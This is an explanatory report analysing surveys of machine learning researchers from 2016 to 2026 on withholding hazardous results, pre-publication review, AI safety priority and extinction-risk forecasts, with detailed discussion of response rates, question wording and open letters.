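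A company's motive for withholding results helps predict which ones it will withhold. A company protecting its lead has reason to withhold valuable results even if they are harmless, and unflattering ones, such as a test in which its own model did badly. It can publish once rivals have caught up. A company that fears misuse should withhold only dangerous results, and should want to warn people who could prepare a defence.

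Many decisions are consistent with both caution and self-interest. A company that keeps its model weights private and sells access through an API protects its revenue and can also cut off abusive customers. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive is behind the decision, and the company may well have both.

The surveys probably understate how much industry differs from academia in practice, because they mainly reach company researchers who are free to publish. In the 2022 survey, 62% of industry respondents described their jobs as publication-oriented. Engineers whose employers forbid them to publish would rarely appear in that sample or the 2019 one, whatever their views on the rule.

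## Did attitudes shift after 2022?

Nobody has measured whether machine learning researchers became more or less willing to withhold hazardous results after 2022, and no team appears to have repeated the 2019 publication questions. In the surveys that span those years, researchers answered questions about how much priority AI safety research deserves, how fast the field should move, and what worries them most. Their forecasts changed a lot, but their views on what the field should do changed much less.

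The natural dividing line is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and introduced language models to the general public. The three surveys of ordinary researchers most relevant to restraint in publishing all took place before then, in autumn 2019 and spring 2022.

### What would count as a shift

To detect a shift, a team has to ask comparable people the same question before and after 2022. Otherwise, the results may differ because the wording changed or because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind.

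Suppose that in 2019 a fifth of conference authors followed AI safety closely, and that 80% of them favoured pre-publication review, compared with 55% of everyone else. Overall support would be 60%. If two fifths of authors followed safety closely by 2026, and opinion within each group stayed the same, support would rise to 65%. A conference planning a review policy would care about the 65%, because it describes current authors. Finding out whether ChatGPT changed minds would require surveying the people who answered in 2019 again. This can be done, since Zhang and colleagues invited people who had answered a 2016 survey to take theirs.

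A repeat would also need enough answers. With 373 people in each round and support near 60%, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{373}} \approx 0.036$$

so support would have to move by about seven points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Even an exact repeat of the 2019 survey would be hard to interpret. A researcher who rated the sharing of "trained models" in 2019 may have been thinking of a program that labels photographs, but today the phrase would suggest far more capable systems. Different answers would show a real change of opinion about what to release, but that change could come from the models as much as from the researchers' values.

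### Why the existing surveys can't be lined up

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the most likely organization to repeat the 2019 survey, since four of the six people behind it worked there. GovAI surveyed one group twice, in 2022 and 2023, but these were local government officials in the United States. In its other survey on restraint, announced in GovAI's *New Survey*, Schuett and colleagues asked hand-picked specialists about AGI labs.

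The other candidate is a survey series by AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The series concentrates on forecasts and the effects of AI, and none of its reported results concerns publishing or withholding research.

Without a repeated survey, the apparent trend depends on which two surveys are compared. Support for review before publication was 60% in 2019 and 98% in 2023, but the 2023 respondents were 51 specialists in AI risk and governance. Other surveys could suggest the opposite trend. In 2022, 59% of language researchers called it unethical to build and release easily misused systems, while in 2024 a majority of respondents wanted advanced models to be open-source. In both comparisons, the surveys asked different people different questions.

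### The priority of AI safety research

Since 2016, AI researchers have answered survey questions about whether AI safety research should have more priority, and these form the longest run of comparable answers.

| Fieldwork | Who answered | Share wanting more priority |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 47% |
| Autumn 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 68% |
| October 2023 | Authors at six leading venues | about 70% |
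| December 2024 | Authors at six leading venues | 72% |

Zhang and colleagues ran the 2019 survey, and AI Impacts ran the other three. The 2023 figure comes from a report by the news site DailyAI. The 2024 figure comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on results that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

Taken at face value, the table shows that nearly all of the growth came before 2020. The share rose by 21 points in the three years to 2019 and by about four in the next five years, which included the release of ChatGPT.

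The 21-point increase is weaker evidence of a change in attitudes than it appears, because the question changed. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the definition of AI safety research after consulting people who worked on it. The 2019 version was about making systems robust, trustworthy and faithful to their operators' intentions, which most engineers want anyway, so a respondent who was sceptical of warnings about runaway machines could easily support more of it. The same person would probably have been less supportive if the definition had emphasised the dangers of AI. Giving each definition to a random half of one sample would show how much of the increase came from the wording.

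Later surveys offer a partial check. If the 2023 survey reused the 2016 safety question, the new definition would not explain the rise from 47% in 2016 to about 70% in 2023. The timing of the rise would be less certain, because only the 2019 survey, which changed the wording, places it before 2020. If the new definition added ten points in 2019, for example, the share under the old definition would have been 58% that year, and about half of the total rise would have come afterwards.

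The samples also changed. According to AI Impacts, the 2022 round had about 700 participants from two venues, and the 2023 round had 2,778 from six. The best comparison in the series is therefore between 2023 and 2024. The two-point rise between those rounds could well be chance, since it is about 1.4 standard errors even if every respondent answered the question.

The share of researchers who want more safety research could hold steady at 70% even if researchers came to want much more of it than before, because the question asks about priority relative to the present. A researcher who wanted safety spending to double in 2019, and then saw it double, should answer "about the same" in 2024 if her views have not changed. If she still answers "more", she wants more spending than she did in 2019.

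It is also a long way from wanting more safety research to wanting less publication. In the 2019 survey, one step up the priority scale went with only about a quarter of a point more support for pre-publication review. If 4% of researchers each moved up one step between 2019 and 2024, and the link were causal, average support for review would rise by

$$0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.01$$

of a point. Nobody could detect that. The whole rise since 2016 would add only about 0.06. If researchers did become much more willing to withhold results, the priority series would give almost no sign of it.

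### Forecasts moved more than preferences

The clearest sign that researchers' thinking changed after 2022 comes from AI Impacts, which asks them to estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which they gave this an even chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, but 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

Their estimates of the danger rose too. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In December 2024 the median was 10%. The doubling may reflect only a small shift in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their answers. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave a chance of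 10% or more. If that share had been two points lower, the median would have been below 10%.

What researchers want has changed less. AI Impacts asked them what worldwide pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, as Portfolio reported. The share who wanted a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%.

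On one item in the 2024 round, around seven in ten respondents thought there was reason for substantial or extreme concern that AI could help dangerous groups obtain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. That concern is a reason to withhold some results, but someone who shares it might prefer to control laboratory supplies, or to have AI services refuse to help make such tools, and publish as before.

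The surveys may also be losing researchers at the leading AI companies, whose views matter most. AI Impacts invites people who have published at certain venues, and the survey team thinks its sample probably underrepresents these researchers because their companies publish less and less there. If staff who cannot publish drop off the invitation list between rounds, a change in the results may partly reflect their absence.

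A more recent poll is weak evidence of growing caution. Cybernews, a technology news outlet, questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, nearly 40% wanted development of the most powerful models to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace. So more than half wanted at least a slowdown, compared with 34% in the AI Impacts round of December 2024.

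The gap is too large for the small sample alone to explain, since the margin of error for 103 people is at most about ten points. But Cybernews asked about the most powerful models, while AI Impacts asked about AI development in general. Cybernews also offered a halt as a separate answer. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes the Cybernews respondents as people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, which is a looser criterion than authorship at six leading venues. The poll also followed a tense few weeks in which an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, warning of human extinction. Researchers may well have become more cautious in 2026, but this poll cannot show whether the change is lasting or a reaction to the news.

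### What worried researchers in the summer of 2024

The University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, with 4,260 responses, is the largest post-2022 survey of researchers' worries. It ran only once, in June and July 2024, so it cannot show a trend. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

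In written answers about what worried them most, respondents most often mentioned malicious use (10.6%) and incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), followed by misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was much less common, at 3.4%. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned harmful, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use.

The order of the top two depends on how the team sorted the answers. One researcher drafted the categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team then refined them. O'Donovan and colleagues give the reply "Its a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands" as an example of inappropriate use, but someone else could fairly have filed it under malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described a specific case. So we can't tell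 from the answers whether people who fear misuse think the danger comes from published papers, downloadable models or products on sale.

The low figure for existential risk also needs careful reading, because respondents could name only one main worry and may have taken other dangers seriously too. Another 4.0% named the closely related problem of keeping AI systems under human control. The AI Impacts round five months later asked respondents to rate a list of dangers one by one, and 46% saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with badly set goals.

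The form of the question matters just as much for malicious use. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 37.9% picked it as the main danger of the next ten years, more than three times the share in 2024. This does not show that fear of misuse tripled. The London team let people write anything and sorted the replies into 51 categories, including a separate one for disinformation. Cybernews reported a few broad categories and counted cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons together as malicious use.

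### Openness and responsibility in the London survey

The survey had several items on openness and responsibility, but none of its reported results is about withholding a dangerous finding. Most respondents wanted advanced models to be open-source, and the survey's wording made no exception for dangerous models. Two thirds thought the makers of AI systems should be responsible for their systems' effects in the world. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because developers of a technology have often passed such responsibility on to its users.

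This contrasts with the impact statements of 2021, in which authors often described misuse of their work as beyond their control. Researchers may accept more responsibility than they used to, but the difference could also come from whose responsibility was being judged. Authors writing about their own papers have a reason to play down their part in any harm. The 2024 respondents were judging "the people who create AI systems", and many may have pictured a large company. Most of them worked in universities or research organisations, so plenty could agree without thinking of themselves.

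Researchers can hold developers responsible for harm without supporting withholding. One researcher may think that a developer should publish freely and then answer for the damage, as a car maker pays for faulty brakes. Another may think that a responsible developer keeps a dangerous model private. Both would give the same answer to the question about responsibility.

The full survey report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), adds that researchers and the public disagree about who should ensure that people use AI safely. It also found that researchers want the public involved once a technology is in use, not when people are deciding what to develop. Decisions to withhold a result are made at that earlier stage, so respondents who hold this view would presumably leave them to researchers.

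Four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Neither this survey nor the AI Impacts round later that year found a majority for speeding up or slowing down.

### Openness depends on what is released

A large 2025 survey found that researchers' support for openness depends on what a conference would make public, but it covered only peer review. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,385 responses collected between 26 August and 7 September. The organisers of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, sent the questionnaire to everyone who had taken part in the 2025 meeting as an author, reviewer or organiser.

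| What the conference would release | Support |
|---|---|
| Reviews of all submitted papers | 33% |
| Reviews of accepted papers, and of rejected ones if the authors choose | 56% |
| All rejected manuscripts | 27% |

The first two rows were mutually exclusive answers, so 89% wanted the conference to release at least some reviews. Only about a quarter wanted it to publish every rejected paper. The most common fear was that reviewers at the next conference would score a paper lower if they could see that another conference had rejected it.

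Rao and colleagues did not ask about hazards, and keeping a rejected manuscript private is meant to protect its authors, not the public. A researcher who wants that protection might still insist on publishing a method that helps criminals. The survey is useful mainly as evidence that the field's openness is not one fixed principle, because researchers weigh it against other interests. They also did so in 2019, when they were more insistent on sharing results than on sharing trained models.

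The same survey is a good example of how hard it is to measure change. Rao and colleagues compared their results with a 2013 survey of people who had taken part in ICLR. In 2013, 80% said they would recommend fully open reviewing over closed reviewing. In 2025 only 33% chose the fully open policy for reviews, which looks like a collapse. But the 2013 question offered two options and the 2025 question offered three. If about five in six of the people who now prefer the middle option would choose fully open reviewing when forced to pick one of the extremes, then

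$$33\% + \tfrac{5}{6} \times 56\% \approx 80\%$$

and opinion would not have changed at all.

Other comparisons suggest that some enthusiasm did fade. The share who thought open reviewing made decisions fairer fell from 75% in 2013 to about 55% in 2025, and the share who said public comments had helped them improve a paper fell from about 60% to 30%. The questions in these comparisons were more similar in form, but ICLR had only just adopted open reviewing in 2013 and probably attracted people who liked the idea.

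### Open letters

AI researchers have also signed public letters, which can give a stronger impression of a shift than any survey. In 2023, signatories of Mozilla's joint statement on AI safety and openness defended open models as a help to safety. When *Pacing the Frontier* launched in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it. A reader comparing the two might conclude that the field had moved from defending openness to demanding restraint.

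The signatures can't support that conclusion because a letter records only supporters. The count doesn't distinguish non-signers who read *Pacing the Frontier* and disagreed with it from those who agreed but feared for their jobs, or who never saw it. If 20,000 employees at the companies concerned could have signed, 1,100 signatures would be 5.5% of them, but the share who agreed could be anywhere from about that to most of them.

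In a large field, a minority view can also attract many signatures. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 different authors of AI papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024. If only one in 150 of them agreed with a letter, it could collect 1,100 signatures. Two letters with opposite aims could each collect thousands in the same month.

The number of signatures also cannot be tracked over time the way a percentage can, because it depends on how many people the organisers reach, how well known the first signatories are, what is in the news that week, and whether employers object. The 2026 letter was for company employees, while the 2023 statement was open to a wider range of people.

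Letters are also hard to interpret because people sign the whole text or none of it, so a signatory may care about one paragraph and merely tolerate the rest. *Pacing the Frontier* is about the speed of development, and someone can consistently want companies to build powerful models more slowly and to publish more of what they learn about them. Even a perfect count of its supporters would therefore be weak evidence of their views on withholding results.

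Interviews with company insiders have the same weakness. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom spoke openly about human extinction. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the organisers acknowledge that the group is not representative, because they approached people through their own contacts, most of those who agreed had something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

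Ticking "somewhat agree" on an anonymous form, as 147 of the 373 people did on pre-publication review in 2019, carries no risk. An employee who signs a public letter about her own industry risks annoying her manager, so her signature is better evidence that she means it. More than 1,100 such signatures show that a sizeable group inside the companies held the view strongly enough to say so in public. They don't show whether that group had grown since 2022, or whether its members had always held the view and only now had a letter to sign.

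## Could low response rates or question wording mislead us?

They could, and the most likely errors would overstate researchers' support for pre-publication review. In the 2019 survey, 17% of the people invited responded, and they were more junior and more likely to work in academia than those who didn't. Overall support would fall below half if support among non-respondents were about 12 points lower than among respondents, but nobody has measured that difference. The form of the question probably also increased agreement somewhat, though no experiment shows by how much.

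### Who answered in 2019

Zhang and colleagues looked up public information about their respondents and about a random 446 of the people who had not replied.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Enrolled in a PhD | 33% | 20% |
| Average h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| First degree from Asia | 39% | 43% |
| Men | 91% | 89% |

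The h-index measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. Someone with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

The industry row looks reassuring, but many people work in both sectors. In the academia row, 20% of respondents had no university post, compared with 32% of non-respondents. If the 446 non-respondents are typical, about 20% of the invited academics answered, compared with only about 12% of other invitees. Likewise, about 26% of the invited PhD students answered, compared with 15% of other invitees.

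When the team analysed all these characteristics together, a low h-index and an academic job still predicted a reply, but PhD enrolment no longer clearly did. Students probably replied more often because, like other people with few citations, they were early in their careers.

This skew matters most for claims about particular groups. About 105 of the 524 respondents worked wholly outside academia, and fewer will have reached the publication questions, so the comparison between academia and industry is weak evidence about this group. Well-cited researchers, who would often take part in a review as senior authors, are scarce in the sample for a similar reason. The 2019 figures therefore can't support claims such as "senior researchers favour review" or "company researchers favour review".

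Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the differences but saw no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias". They said their survey had more respondents, a higher response rate and wider global coverage than the others they had reviewed. The skew in the table seems too small to change the overall result much. PhD students make up 33% of respondents but only about 22% of everyone invited. If support for review were 20 points higher among students than among others, correcting their share would lower total support by about two points. The gap would have to be about 90 points to bring support down from 60% to 50%.

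But that only deals with characteristics anyone can look up. Two professors with the same employer and h-index may hold opposite views about publication, and one may ignore survey invitations while the other answers them.

### How different would the non-respondents have to be?

Let *r* be the response rate, *p* the share of respondents in favour and *x* the share of non-respondents in favour. Support among everyone invited is

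$$rp + (1-r)x$$

With 17% responding and 60% of them in favour, support is exactly half when

$$x = \frac{0.5 - 0.17 \times 0.60}{0.83} \approx 0.48$$

If fewer than about 48% of non-respondents would have agreed, supporters are a minority of the people invited. Only 12% of those invited answered the question about review, which raises the threshold for that question to about 49%.

Supporters of review led opponents by 26 points among the 373 respondents. Opponents would be ahead overall only if they led by more than about four points among the people who did not answer.

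A majority among respondents is a majority of the whole population only if enough non-respondents would also have agreed. The share needed rises towards 50% as the response rate falls, because non-respondents come to make up nearly the whole population. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, about 5% answered, and 59% of them opposed releasing easily misused systems. That majority disappears if fewer than about 49.5% of the non-respondents would have agreed.

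A 12-point gap would be likely if people had decided whether to answer because of the topic. Kaffee and colleagues ran that risk by putting "Dual Use" in the title of their questionnaire. The risk was smaller in the 2019 survey, which had two questions on review and sharing and also covered forecasts, migration, trust and military uses. Few people can have opened or ignored it because of their views on publication.

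Respondents might still have been unusually interested in AI safety, which was associated with support for review. Based on the published association, the typical non-respondent would have to be a full step lower on both familiarity and priority for average support to fall from 0.34 to −0.06, roughly an even split. That would be a big difference between people from the same author lists, though respondents and non-respondents could also differ in ways unrelated to safety.

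The 84 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 offer a better check than employers and citations. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues compared their backgrounds with those of the 268 who did not reply the second time. Of the 84, 14% had a first degree from Asia, compared with 29% of the others. The 2016 survey also recorded opinions, including how much priority AI safety deserved, so the two groups could be compared on those too. If the 268 had cared as much about safety in 2016 as the 84, a large gap between respondents and non-respondents in 2019 would be less plausible, but if they had cared much less, the majority for review would look less reliable.

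Differences in who responds can also make support for restraint look lower than it is. Women were about two thirds as likely as the average researcher to answer the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, and in the language survey women were 21 percentage points more likely than men to call the release of easily misused systems unethical. Since women are only about one in ten of these researchers, their lower response rate would change an overall result by less than a point.

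### What counts as a response

A response rate also depends on whom the organisers count, as two large surveys show.

| | University College London, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 18,459 working addresses |
| Opened or started | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (17.7%) |
| Answered at least one question | not reported | 2,778 (15.0%) |
| Finished | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (14.4%) |
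| Analysed | 4,260 (4.3%) | up to 2,778, depending on the question |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate and label it RR6, one of the American Association for Public Opinion Research's definitions. They analysed only completed questionnaires with a ticked consent box, which probably explains why they left out a fifth of the people who finished.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, reports a response rate of 4% for the London team's survey and 15% for her own 2023 survey. Both figures are defensible, but the first counts only the answers the London team analysed, while the second counts everyone who answered a question. If we count only people who finished, the rates are 5.3% and 14.4%, so hers is still nearly three times as high. The London team offered no payment, whereas Grace's survey offered respondents $50 each, after a trial in which people who were offered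 the money answered much more often.

The response rate also depends on which people are counted. AI Impacts started with about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and sent invitations, of which 1,607 failed. The 2,650 people who finished the survey are 14% of the working addresses but 12% of the names. The 14% figure is a better measure of willingness to take part, because people who never received an invitation did not refuse. But their absence still biases the result if their views differ from those of the people who were reached.

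Low response rates are normal for surveys like these. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. This means only that AI researchers are no harder to reach than other people. A survey with a typical response rate can still be heavily biased.

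### The dispute over AI Impacts' surveys

Critics have objected to the questions in AI Impacts' surveys and to the mix of people who answer them, and the same criticisms could apply to surveys about publication.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 round, whose median estimate was a 5% chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect disaster, and some told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen. Other critics pointed to funders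 connected with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the survey invitation because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior researchers, people with less email and people with a stronger wish to be heard would be overrepresented. The 2019 figures fit her suspicion about junior researchers, since PhD students were far more likely than others to answer that survey. In the 2023 data, however, seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was.

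Grace's reply for AI Impacts is strongest against the claim that worried people skewed the result. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit partway in protest. Only 10.3% reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given those impacts little or no thought gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else.

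About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, and Grace considers any bias from them small. In the 2023 round, 58% of those who answered gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. In the worst case, where all 492 people who left would have given a lower figure, the share would have been 49% and the median just below 5%, but that assumption is implausible.

Her evidence is less informative about the 15,189 people who never opened the survey. They did not know the questions, so a protest is unlikely, but some may have recognised the organisation. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Twelve responded, and two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

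The direction of any selection bias is also unclear. The critics suspect that responses skew towards alarm, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

### How far wording moves the answers

Good evidence supports Dietterich's complaint about framing. Much of it comes from AI Impacts itself, which gives different versions of some questions to random groups.

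Half the respondents to the 2023 survey gave the number of years until machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task, and their combined forecast was 17 years. The other half gave the probability that this would happen within set numbers of years, and their answers implied 34 years. The 2019 survey found the same effect. Asking instead about the automation of every *occupation*, which sounds like nearly the same event, moved the 2023 forecast from 2047 to 2116.

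Other changes had small effects or none. Three versions of a question about extinction produced medians of 5% or 10%, and depending on the version, 41% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Adding an example about biased AI systems to the definition of safety research did not affect how much priority respondents thought the research deserved.

The 2022 round also kept the older definition of safety research that Zhang and colleagues had replaced in 2019. In that round, 68% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, the same share as under the new wording. Unless support rose in those three years, the new definition probably did little to increase the 2019 figure.

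Question wording may shift estimates of years and probabilities unusually easily, because few researchers already have a date in mind for the end of human work. They may have firmer views on whether colleagues should discuss a risky paper. But everyone who answered the review question in 2019 saw the same wording, so we don't know how much different wording would have changed their answers.

### Agreeing from habit, and answering to look good

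Survey methodologists distrust questions that ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, because some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, a habit called acquiescence. People are most prone to it when they are tired, in a hurry or unsure, and the review question came late in the questionnaire, with "strongly agree" as the first answer.

Suppose a share *a* of respondents agree automatically and the rest answer sincerely, with a share *t* of them in favour. Measured support is then

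$$a + (1-a)t$$

If one respondent in ten agreed automatically, the measured 60% would correspond to 56% support among the rest. If one in five did, that support would be exactly half. That rate of automatic agreement seems too high for AI researchers, who reject plenty of statements. In the 2022 language survey, for instance, most of those who took a side rejected the claims about scaling up existing methods and about government regulation. Zhang and colleagues did not run the usual test, which is to give a random half of the sample the opposite statement, for example that institutions should leave decisions about publication entirely to authors.

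People also adjust their answers towards what they think others approve of, which is called social desirability bias. This probably raised agreement too, because saying that institutions should discuss the ethics of risky work sounds responsible, while saying that they shouldn't can sound careless. The effect will have been limited because respondents answered online, under a promise of privacy, and because the question included a reminder that review takes up researchers' time, which gave opponents a respectable reason to say no.

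The errors add up. If one respondent in ten agreed automatically, sincere support would be 56%, and a gap of about seven points between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to eliminate the majority. Without automatic agreement, the gap would have to be about 12 points.

But openness is also a respected value in machine learning, and perhaps a more firmly established one. A researcher who often keeps her code private may still answer that others need a very strong reason to do so. The desire for social approval therefore probably inflated the 2019 scores for sharing as well as the support for review, and a researcher who privately thinks the field publishes too much had a reason to understate that view.
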